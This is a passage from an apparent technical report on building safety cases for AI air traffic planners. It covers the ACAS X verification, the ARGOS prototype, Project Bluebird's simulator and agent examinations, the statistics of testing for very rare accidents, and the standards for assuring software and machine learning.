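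Sponsors would also have to decide whether the short-range layer counts towards the safety target. ICAO excludes collision avoidance from that calculation, and EUROCONTROL excludes the ground alert from decisions about sector capacity. A system that gives instructions several minutes ahead could reasonably count as separation provision, but one that acts in the last minute or two looks more like another alarm, and sponsors should leave it out of the calculation.

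### ACAS X as a precedent

Regulators have already accepted ACAS X, the successor to the cockpit system TCAS II. The decisions in ACAS X came from a computer calculation instead of hand-written rules. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system's developers derived the logic.

The designers began with a model of the probability that each of two aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with and without an order to the pilot. Their first priority was to avoid a near collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A lower priority was to avoid disturbing the crew unnecessarily. A computer then calculated the best order for each situation and stored the results in a large table of scores. In flight, the equipment looks up the nearest entries, interpolates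 between them and adjusts the result for factors such as nearby ground.

The developers tested the system in simulation; MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025) mentions millions of simulated near misses and lists fewer false alarms as one of the aims. Such simulations estimate how often the system works in typical encounters, but they can miss unusual combinations of speeds and heights.

Jeannin's team looked for those combinations using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets a stated requirement. For each order, they worked out where the other aircraft could be without risk of a near collision, provided the pilot obeyed. A theorem-proving program confirmed the result. They then compared a development version of the table with these safe regions at 648.6 billion points.

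With a three-second delay before the pilot responded, 2.3 per cent of the points were counterexamples, where the table gave an order outside the safe region although a provably safe one existed. The other 97.7 per cent include unsafe points where no order could help. The points lie closer together in some of the more dangerous situations, and the count ignores how often each situation occurs, so 2.3 per cent is not the failure rate per encounter. In many of the counterexamples, a later order from ACAS X would have corrected the first.

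In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They were 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second, so they would pass in about 22 seconds. Without intervention, they would have crossed the same altitude well before they met and passed more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. The order in the table was "do not climb". The first aircraft levelled off after gaining about 155 feet, just as the other was coming down to that height, and they passed 67 feet apart.

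A major cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The developers were already improving that part of the system when Jeannin's team published. By contrast, the two faults that EUROCONTROL analysed in TCAS II were in a version already in use on aircraft.

The proof assumes perfect measurements and a single other aircraft that flies straight and has no collision avoidance system. It covers only the table's grid points and leaves out the adjustments that the equipment makes in flight. Between grid points, interpolation can select an order that is best at none of the surrounding points.

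In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, former FAA air traffic manager Vincent Bianco argues that the approval of ACAS X has settled whether AI belongs in air traffic management. The work took about 15 years, Bianco writes, with technical standards in 2018, adoption by ICAO in 2022 and European operational approval in March 2025. Bianco attributes the success partly to strict limits on the system's role. ACAS X acts only as a last resort, for the duration of one encounter, and a pilot carries out the order.

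Because of those limits, the precedent helps a forward planner less than Bianco's argument suggests. ACAS X chooses from 16 vertical orders and a "clear of conflict" message, for an encounter that lasts well under a minute. Assuming that aircraft fly straight is reasonable over that time but not over 20 minutes. The planner has to consider every aircraft in the sector, which creates too many possible situations to list in a table. It also acts on aircraft that are still safely apart, most of which would never have come into conflict, so its mistakes can endanger aircraft that were safe.

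The comparison helps sponsors of a learned planner even less. Bianco says that modern versions compress the table with neural networks, but Hobbs and Li mention this only for ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft. Jeannin's team checked a system that used the table itself.

The verification method transfers better than the approval. The safe regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can use the same proof to check each new version. One proposal from Jeannin and colleagues was to test every order against the safe regions in flight and replace any that failed. A planner's checker would work in much the same way, and its proof would still hold after an update to the planner as long as the rules for safe clearances stayed the same.

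### Where ARGOS stands

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany. It is developing ARGOS, the prototype that Carvell and colleagues consider closest to automating controllers' decisions. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system would propose the best conflict-free solutions to the controller and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. On the scale used here, it would work at level 3 most of the time and at level 5 under those conditions.

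Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* contrasts two routes to full automation. One gives the computer more and more functions in all traffic, and inevitably passes through a stage in which people monitor a machine that makes most of the decisions. The other fully automates a limited set of basic situations and then expands that set. The Maastricht centre deliberately took the second route, which avoids some of the problems people have with monitoring.

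If the planner handles only basic flights, somebody or something has to decide which flights are basic. A basic flight can become complicated when its crew asks to avoid a storm, so the safety case would need a rule for returning such a flight to the controller early enough. Night traffic leaves plenty of room for this, but night shifts may also have fewer controllers, and the controller on the night of the Überlingen collision was working alone.

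Hendrickx's initial requirements for a conflict-free solution are 5 nautical miles between aircraft now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. The required separation grows to allow for prediction errors, but it does not cover all of them. If ARGOS predicts that two cruising jets on tracks crossing at right angles will pass exactly 8 miles apart in eight minutes, Paielli and Erzberger's typical error gives them about a 7 per cent chance of passing within 5 miles. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a predicted separation of nearly 10 miles, or almost 17 miles for a plan made 20 minutes ahead. Hendrickx's smaller separations make sense only if ARGOS or a controller can correct the plan later.

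ARGOS would also confirm that aircraft have received their instructions. After sending a new level by data link, the ground system would compare it with the level the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits automatically. For a new route, it would compare the clearance with the path the aircraft's computer is set to fly. These comparisons directly support the claim that the planner's record matches what the crew accepted, and any forward planner should have a similar check.

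Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that ARGOS was not yet in operation, and purchasing records suggest that development continued through the summer. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) invited bids until 22 June for work on the controllers' displays. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) shows that a month later the centre signed a contract worth about €510,000 for a programmer on the prototype. The June tender favours candidates who have built large operational displays and worked to recognised safety standards. This may mean the centre is preparing to use ARGOS in the control room, but the tender gives no date.

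## Gathering evidence from simulation, examinations and live trials

A planner's sponsors have to show that it works, even if reviewers can follow its reasoning. They can gather evidence in four stages, each closer to real traffic: simulation, an examination by qualified controllers, shadow operation, and trials with real aircraft. Each stage will reveal some errors that the previous one missed. But accidents are so rare that even a long, successful trial gives little direct evidence of how often the planner would cause one.

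### Whether the simulator can be trusted

Project Bluebird's agents train and sit tests on the same digital twin, so an error in the twin could make an unsafe planner look safe. The project's engineers set out their argument for trusting the twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. It has the structure of a safety case but a more modest top claim, that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing AI agents. Four arguments support the claim:

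1. The recorded radar tracks, clearances, flight plans and weather match what happened.
2. When the twin replays recorded traffic, the replay matches those records.
3. When the twin simulates flights instead of replaying them, the simulated flights match the replay.
4. Agents receive correct information from the twin, and it measures their performance properly.

Each argument uses the one before it as a reference, so engineers can trace an error to its source. For example, the operational system may record "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then descend too early, even if the simulation were perfect. The engineers correct the record using radar data that show when the real aircraft started down.

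Pepper and colleagues published some of the evidence for the third argument. They simulated a week of descents by the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in the London en route airspace, and compared them with the real flights. The average error in airspeed was 17 knots, compared with 23 knots for BADA, the standard performance model. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. These are clear improvements, but if an error of 566 feet a minute lasted two minutes, the predicted altitude would be wrong by more than the vertical separation minimum. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and the assurance framework gives July to September 2019 as the model's training period, so some flights may have been in both sets. Sponsors should therefore repeat the comparison on another year's traffic.

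The twin also has to reproduce the variety of real flights. Pepper and colleagues compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent. The share of flights that had finished descending by a given time differed by up to about 16 percentage points. The engineers have not set a pass mark for this comparison, because a sensible one would depend on the aircraft type and the amount of data. As a starting point, they check whether the distributions seem similar and whether new versions of the model do better than old ones. A safety case would need a pass mark based on how large a mismatch would noticeably change the planner's measured failure rate.

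For the trainee controllers' exercises, the twin has to match the training college's simulator rather than real traffic. Engineers gave the twin the clearances that trainees had issued and compared its flight paths with the simulator's. In all 31 practice exercises, the average errors were well below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways, which are half the separation minimums. This is good evidence that the twin reproduces the simulator's behaviour, but the simulator leaves out most of the uncertainty of real flight.

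The engineers do not claim that the twin has been assured yet. Their argument covers the twin's accuracy, not the safety of any agent. They also leave open whether the twin and an agent can be assured separately, because the two might interact in unexpected ways.

The biggest gap for a forward planner is the look-ahead time. The framework measures prediction errors over six seconds and from one clearance to the next, but the planner in the scope statement acts up to 25 minutes ahead. The traffic data also exclude emergencies and military flights, and staff must set up events such as radio failures by hand. A language model can generate extra scenarios for the twin, and GPT-5 reliably produced the requested numbers of aircraft and routes in tests without conflicts. Those tests do not show how often such traffic occurs in reality, so sponsors can use the scenarios to find faults but not to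 estimate a failure rate.

### The trainee controllers' examination

NATS gives its trainees a five-month basic course, with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course's examination for AI agents. They tested the rule-based Hawk and the optimiser Falcon.

Each agent controlled three 30-minute simulated exercises that the team had kept out of its training. An instructor watched each run, graded each competency on a four-point scale, and wrote down the reasons. A separate assessor then read all the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. The agents sent their clearances through a computer interface, so the examination left out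 radio communication. It also left out human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

To test whether instructors agreed, the team had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and others by agents. Agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone ranks the runs identically and averages about 0.14 if seven people score at random. The instructors broadly agreed on which runs were better, but not closely enough for a borderline result to depend on one person's grade. They were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

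| Agent and date | Judged satisfactory | Judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | Safety, controlling, planning, coordination |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

In January, Hawk failed three times to get aircraft to the levels agreed with the next sector, and the assessor found its plans short-term. Its developers changed the rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August every aircraft reached its agreed level.

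Slow computing contributed to one of the January failures. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the trade body of air navigation providers, NATS's Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blames processing power, not the agent's logic, but this makes little difference to a safety case because an agent too slow in the examination would also be too slow in a control room. Sponsors should test the planner on the computers that will run it in service.

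Hawk's pass in planning is less relevant to a forward planner than it sounds. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) states that Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, although controllers can judge whether its behaviour is consistent with having a plan. When a trainee moves an aircraft into position early, an examiner can reasonably infer that the trainee has thought ahead and could do so in other situations. Hawk's rules can produce the same behaviour without that ability. A 30-minute run is also barely long enough for a speed change made 25 minutes before a conflict to take effect.

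The second attempt is also weaker evidence because Hawk's developers had read detailed reports on the first. The assurance framework calls for testing agents on all 12 versions of the examination, and sponsors should reserve some of them for an agent whose developers have had no feedback on those versions. Even a full pass would be an early step, since human trainees who pass go on to advanced training rather than to live traffic.

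### Failing on safety without losing separation

Neither agent lost separation in the runs the assessors described. Falcon failed on safety because in several situations it had not ensured separation, and the aircraft stayed apart only because their flights went as expected. The assessor noted six such failures by Hawk, and one unsafe clearance that Hawk issued before giving the necessary headings.

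Such errors are unlikely to cause a loss of separation during a short examination. Suppose an agent clears an aircraft to climb through another's level, and the two will stay apart unless the climb is unusually slow, which happens one time in 50. If the agent does this six times in 90 minutes, the chance that all six climbs go well is 0.98⁶, or about 89 per cent. An examiner who counted only losses of separation would therefore pass this agent nearly nine times out of ten. In continuous service, the agent would issue four such clearances an hour. One would go wrong about every 12 or 13 hours, and a controller would have to notice it in time.

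The twin can also check this automatically. Its "technical safety" measure projects each aircraft's path with wide margins for uncertainty and tests whether the aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. Sponsors can run that test on thousands of hours of simulated traffic, while instructors look for errors the measure does not cover.

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon. The controllers thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft that was closing on another at 12 knots, or only a mile every five minutes. They also did not understand why Hawk kept another aircraft on a heading when it could have resumed its own navigation. An aircraft given an unnecessary heading needs another instruction to get back to its route. Repeated errors of this kind made the controllers more negative about the agent. The study is preliminary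 and does not measure how often the errors occur, but sponsors could use the same method to find faults they had not thought to measure.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the planner receives live data but cannot send clearances to aircraft. In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe Project Bluebird's plan for such a trial in 2026. Data would flow one way from the Swanwick control centre to the digital twin, where an agent would instruct simulated copies of the real aircraft. The researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the controllers on duty. The project does not appear to have published results yet.

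Shadow operation gives direct evidence about the planner's data and computing. Sponsors can measure how often live data arrive late or incomplete, whether the planner finishes its calculations in time, and how often traffic goes outside the planner's operating limits. They can also test its predictions for flights that nobody diverted.

It is much harder to show that the planner's decisions would have been safe. Suppose the planner proposes slowing jet B at 14:02 to prevent a conflict with jet A at 14:25. Nobody sends the proposal, and at 14:10 the controller turns jet A instead. The jets pass safely, but this is no evidence that slowing B would have worked. The controller's choice of another remedy doesn't prove the planner wrong either. If the planner replans from the real traffic every few seconds, it always starts from a situation that controllers have kept in order, and never has to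 deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions.

A fair comparison has to let the planner's decisions play out in simulation:

1. Choose the starting times in advance, including busy periods, and copy the live traffic into the twin at those times.
2. Give the planner only the information that was available at the time. The twin already supports this, because agents receive the forecast wind while the "true" wind that moves the aircraft stays hidden.
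3. Let the planner control the copied traffic for at least an hour without resetting it to match the real traffic.
4. Give qualified controllers the same starting traffic in the twin, with the same winds, climb rates and pilot delays.
5. Ask instructors to grade recordings of both without telling them which is which, and apply the same automatic measures to both.

The fourth step is needed because replaying the real controllers' recorded clearances in the simulation would make the controllers look worse than they are. Those clearances were responses to what the aircraft really did. If an aircraft climbs more slowly in the simulation, a controller would react, but the recorded clearances stay the same.

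Neighbouring sectors cause a similar problem because the twin replays their traffic exactly as it flew. If the planner delays a jet by three minutes, the jet may enter the next sector in front of a recorded aircraft that cannot respond. The simulation would then show a conflict that the next controller might easily have prevented. In an earlier Bluebird trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled the airspace from 20,000 to 30,000 feet above London while people controlled the sector above it. Sponsors could use the same arrangement and count the extra work the planner creates for neighbouring controllers.

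Suppose sponsors compare 1,000 such hours. In 18, only the controllers fail to ensure separation, in 10 only the planner does, and in 2 both do. The planner therefore fails in 12 hours and the controllers in 20, but a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the two were equally good. Whatever the totals, sponsors should study the 10 hours in which only the planner failed, because those are risks the planner would add.

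### Live trials in limited airspace

Simulation cannot show how real crews, airlines and controllers will respond to the planner, so the next stage is a trial with real aircraft in a small area. Operation Blue Skies, a British trial of AI advice on avoiding climate-warming vapour trails, is a useful model, although it is not about separation. According to The National's *Flight path changes aim to cut planes' climate-warming contrails* (2026), the trial will adjust the altitude of commercial flights over the eastern half of the North Atlantic. Imperial College London will assess the effects independently. Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI) says the changes will be minor and go through standard air traffic control channels, on about 20 to 40 test days in each of two winters.

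A planner's first live trial could use small changes, normal clearances and an outside assessor. Sponsors should decide beforehand which events would stop the trial. If controllers approve every clearance, the results are evidence about the planner and the controllers together. A trial could be free of incidents only because a controller blocked three dangerous proposals, so sponsors have to record every rejected proposal and work out what would have happened if the controller had issued it.

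The purpose of a trial also limits what sponsors can conclude from it. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that SMART, which started in a limited mode around Washington, is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. A good record on delays and cancellations would be weak evidence that a planner can keep aircraft separated.

### Why testing alone cannot prove very low accident rates

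Even a trial with no accidents proves little about rare ones. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without an accident, sponsors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Flying without an accident | Flight hours | 95% upper limit on the accident rate |
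|---|---|---|
| One sector with 20 aircraft, for a year | 175,000 | 1 in 58,000 hours |
| Fifty such sectors, for ten years | 88 million | 1 in 29 million hours |
| All the world's jets, for four years | 300 million | 1 in 100 million hours |

Demonstrating ICAO's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁹ would take 600 million hours. By the same rule, 90 minutes of examination with no losses of separation would only establish an upper limit of two losses an hour.

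A safe planner could also fail the test through bad luck. If its true rate were one accident in a billion hours, it would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one accident in 300 million hours. After one accident, sponsors would need about 474 million hours in total to support the same claim. Strictly, they would have to start again after every software change that could affect safety.

Simulation can supply the flight hours needed for a safety case, but those hours cannot prove that the planner is safe. Bluebird's twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. With 20 aircraft in the sector, a thousand copies of the twin could simulate 300 million flight hours in less than two weeks. But if the twin never generates the fault that would cause a real accident, running it for longer will not reveal that fault.

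In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether reliability growth models could avoid the very long tests needed to show that software almost never fails. These models take the times between failures as engineers fix faults and extrapolate the trend. If failures come after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours, the model might predict the next after 10,000. But to support a claim about 100 million hours, sponsors would have to observe extremely rare failures or assume that the trend continues far beyond the data. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing.

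The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But the teams may find the same cases difficult, and then their versions would fail together more often. To confirm the rate of one in 100 million by testing, sponsors would need 300 million cases without a joint failure, as many as they would need to confirm that rate for a single program.

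In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence, including tests, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They argued that each kind of evidence can support only a limited claim. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but still cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that some systems need.

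A clean record is weak evidence of safety by itself. Suppose engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only 50 per cent, so a planner that had run for ten years without failing would have an even chance of failing in the next ten. To be much more confident than that, the engineers need some other reason to believe that the planner is safe.

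*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level. The standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What can supplement testing

These arguments still leave room for measuring software reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that doing so is useful for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Supporting a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 speed changes are dangerous takes about 30,000 speed changes with no dangerous ones, which is feasible. It is harder to derive an accident rate from claims of that size.

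**Counting precursors.** Sponsors can count events that happen more often than accidents, such as losses of separation or failures to ensure separation. SESAR's limit is one imminent loss of separation per 10,000 flight hours. Sponsors could show that a sector with 20 aircraft meets this limit after about two months without one.

This assumes that the planner does not change how often a precursor leads to an accident. Suppose the planner halves the number of losses of separation, but each is ten times as likely to end in a collision because the controller has stopped watching those aircraft. The risk of collision then rises fivefold even though the count has improved. Sponsors should therefore also record how close the aircraft came, who noticed the problem and how much time was left. These records would show some changes in how often precursors lead to accidents, but not a rare fault that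 causes a collision without warning.

**Rare-event simulation.** Engineers can also make the simulator produce dangerous situations more often, then correct the results to account for this. If they simulate slow climbs 100 times as often as they occur, each resulting loss of separation counts as one-hundredth of an event. Or they can save every run in which two aircraft get unusually close and restart it many times with different winds and pilot responses. If there are seven increasingly dangerous stages and a tenth of the runs at each stage get through it, the overall probability is one in 10 million. With 1,000 runs at each stage, engineers could estimate this probability from 7,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 10 million to produce a single case.

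The estimate depends on the simulator being right about extreme conditions, which have the fewest real flights to check it against. Most of Bluebird's published validation concerns averages and common aircraft. The assurance framework states that operational use would require stricter evidence, including a search for ways the system could fail and measures of extreme errors. Engineers can also simulate only the dangerous conditions they have thought of, so they can add more slow climbs but may still miss a kind of data error that nobody foresaw.

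A simple design, a careful development process and a good record in an earlier version are reasons for confidence in a planner before its first test, but they are difficult to turn into a number. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) approach this problem in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* by considering an expert's stated confidence in a claim.

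Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 clearances are dangerous, but has not said how many might be dangerous if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, all of them would be. The overall chance that the next clearance is dangerous would then be just over 1 per cent, almost all of it from the expert's 1 per cent doubt. To reduce that chance to one in 1,000, the expert would have to be about 99.91 per cent confident. A few successful tests rule out the worst case, so prior evidence and testing work better together than separately. But this assumes that the expert's confidence is justified and that evidence from an earlier version still applies to the new one.

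Sponsors probably cannot prove the whole planner correct, but they may be able to prove a simple checker correct. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how an assessor can combine such a proof with test results from a more complex system. The assessor estimates the probability that the checker contains any fault at all, rather than how often it fails.

If tests show that the planner produces a dangerous clearance at most once in 10,000 cases, and the assessor gives the checker a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault, the probability that a dangerous clearance gets past the checker is at most one in a million per case. Multiplying the two figures is more defensible here than with two separately written programs, because two imperfect programs may both fail on the same difficult case, while a checker without faults will not fail on any case.

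The assessor must still justify the 1 per cent, which has to include the chance of an error in the proof or in the computer that runs the checker. The assessor must also consider whether the same misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. A correct proof shows only that the checker meets its specification. If the specification assumes that crews have received every clearance on record, a checker that meets it could still approve a clearance that puts two aircraft on a collision course.

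## Meeting the standards for software and machine learning

Testing alone cannot show that an accident rate is very low, so a planner's safety case also needs evidence of how engineers built the software. An established standard lists what that evidence should contain for conventional air traffic software. Regulators and industry are still writing the equivalent for software that learns from data.

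### How engineers assure ground software today

The US standards body RTCA published DO-278A in 2011 for the ground systems used in communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the standard as ED-109A.

Analysts work out the worst credible effect if the software stops or gives a wrong output. That effect determines the assurance level, from AL1 for software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident down to AL6 for software with no effect on safety. AL3 corresponds roughly to a major effect. Stricter levels require developers to meet more objectives and people other than the author to check more of the work.

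The independent checker, for example, must block any change of level that could leave two aircraft less than 1,000 feet apart. Engineers break this rule into detailed requirements, such as what to do when an altitude report is missing. Programmers write code for each requirement, and testers derive their tests from the requirements. Traceability means keeping records that link every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers can use these records to find required functions that were never coded, like the handling of duplicate waypoint codes in the British failure of 2023, and code that does something nobody asked for. At AL3 the tests have to run every statement in the program. At AL1 they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

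### Why a learned model does not fit

Suppose the planner includes a neural network that predicts how fast aircraft climb. Its output depends on thousands of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions match recorded flights. Sponsors can write a requirement for the network as a whole, such as a limit on its altitude error after six minutes. But no engineer breaks that requirement down into rules for heavy jets or hot days, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their draft standard for machine learning, identifies this as a gap in the current approach, because a machine develops the detailed design and people can't read it directly or trace it to the system's requirements.

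Developers may also learn almost nothing from the coverage tests about how well a simple neural network will predict the next climb. The program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so predicting a single climb may execute every statement in it and meet the AL3 coverage objective.

Much of what would normally be in the requirements is in the training data instead. If the data contain no climbs on very hot days, a reviewer could read all the code without noticing the gap. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an early paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that proposed moving the assurance effort to the data and the training, an approach EASA called "learning assurance". EASA thought the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample would perform adequately on operational data outside that sample.

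### What regulators and industry are adding

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the person using them. The last column below gives each level's nearest match on the five-level scale of authority used for the planner.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Planner authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | None |
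| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Levels 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Level 4, and level 5 with close supervision |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Level 5 |

The planner in the scope statement proposes new routes and sends speed changes that a controller can veto, so it would fall under EASA's levels 1 and 2. EASA's first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, covers such systems. EASA published it in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September.

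A second proposal, also still unpublished in September, will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Under the terms of EASA's rulemaking task, the affected regulations include those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing. Until that proposal appears, European sponsors can know broadly what will be required, but not exactly what they will have to show for air traffic equipment.

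EASA's guidance is further ahead than its rules. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August, that would add level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which includes hand-written expert rules) (EASA, 2026).

The joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

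The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, with reinforcement learning left for the second. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers cannot use the first issue if the hazard assessment calls for an assurance level stricter than AL3. A planner that sent clearances with no controller overseeing it would very probably need a stricter level. Its sponsors could still use a learned predictor if conventional software, built to that stricter level, checked every clearance without relying on the prediction. The independent checker's rule for climbs and descents already works without a prediction, but it blocks many safe clearances, so some of the benefit of predicting climbs well is lost.

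The first issue covers neither human factors nor information security. Sponsors need separate evidence on both, because several of the planner's worst hazards involve a controller who trusts a wrong display or an attacker who supplies false data.

In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a standard against which sponsors can demonstrate compliance. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the people who design and operate it.

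Of these documents, the University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), comes closest to giving sponsors a ready-made argument to fill in. Its six stages cover a learned component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fit it into a template argument that becomes part of the system's safety case. Sponsors can use AMLAS now, but following it does not count as approval.

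### A climb-rate predictor, step by step

The planner in the scope statement leaves climbing flights to the controllers, but it still needs to predict them because a cruising jet it has slowed could come too close to one. Suppose a learned component predicts each climbing aircraft's altitude six minutes ahead, and the planner alerts the controller if a slowed jet may come too close.

This is a sensible first use of machine learning. NASA (2023) recommended starting with simple uses that are not critical to safety, then moving to functions with clear requirements, a way to check the output and a way to intervene. Here, each prediction can be checked against radar six minutes later, and a controller is watching the traffic in the meantime. If analysts rate a missed alert as major, the component needs AL3, which the draft standard allows.

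The safety requirement might be that the predicted range contains the true altitude in at least 99.9 per cent of climbs and is never more than 2,000 feet wide. Without the limit on width, a useless prediction of "between 0 and 60,000 feet" would pass. A reviewer should check that the developers derived the 99.9 per cent from the risk allowed for this hazard. If they chose it because their model could achieve it, the rest of the evidence supports the wrong claim.

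**Operating limits.** EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from the narrower, more detailed conditions for which the learned component is designed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers use the component's limits to set data requirements, judge whether a dataset is complete, and decide what happens when an input is outside those limits. The planner's limits specify levels from 30,000 to 40,000 feet with radar working. The predictor's limits would add the aircraft types, the air temperature range and the number of radar returns it needs before its first prediction.

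The evidence is a table that gives the range and expected distribution of each of these parameters and links it to the planner's corresponding limit, if there is one. A reviewer would check for missing parameters, such as aircraft weight, which the ground system usually does not know. If an airline moves a fleet to longer routes and its aircraft become 10 per cent heavier, an aircraft that the model expects to climb at 1,500 feet a minute will be about 800 feet below its predicted height after six minutes, even though every listed parameter is within its limits. Route length is in the flight plan and could be used as a proxy for weight.

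The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Ten aircraft types, four temperature bands and five route-length bands give 200 combinations. A set of 40,000 recorded climbs averages 200 per combination, but some combinations, such as an uncommon type on a long route in hot weather, may have none. The developers should report the count for every combination, then either collect more data for the empty ones or remove them from the operating limits.

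Even a full table can mislead, because controllers influence which climbs run to completion. Suppose 10 climbs in 100 are unusually slow, and controllers interrupt half of the slow ones but only a tenth of the others. If the developers keep only uninterrupted climbs, 5 of the remaining 86 are slow, or about 6 per cent. A model trained on those climbs will underestimate how often slow ones occur, so the reviewer should ask to see the discarded flights.

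If a program sorts the climbs, someone also has to check the program. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that it should be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification.

The evidence for training is a record that lets another team repeat the work: the version of the data, the type of model, the settings, the error measure that training was meant to reduce, and the alternatives the developers rejected. Reviewers should look most closely at the error measure, because most training reduces the average error, while this requirement depends on the rare large ones. A model that was usually within 50 feet but occasionally wrong by 3,000 could have a lower average error than a steadier model and still be much worse for the planner. Reviewers should also ask how a simple physical model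 performed on the same climbs. If it was nearly as good, using a network makes assurance harder for little benefit.

EASA describes learning assurance as a W-shaped process because it adds a second V to the traditional V of writing requirements and then testing against them. Developers check the trained model, convert it into the software that will run in the control centre, and check it again, because the operational computer may round numbers differently or receive data in another format.

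**Independent testing.** To show with 95 per cent confidence that the predictor meets the 99.9 per cent requirement, testers need about 3,000 independent climbs without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. The testers should hold these climbs back from the developers and, as with the calibration tests, report the results for each group separately.

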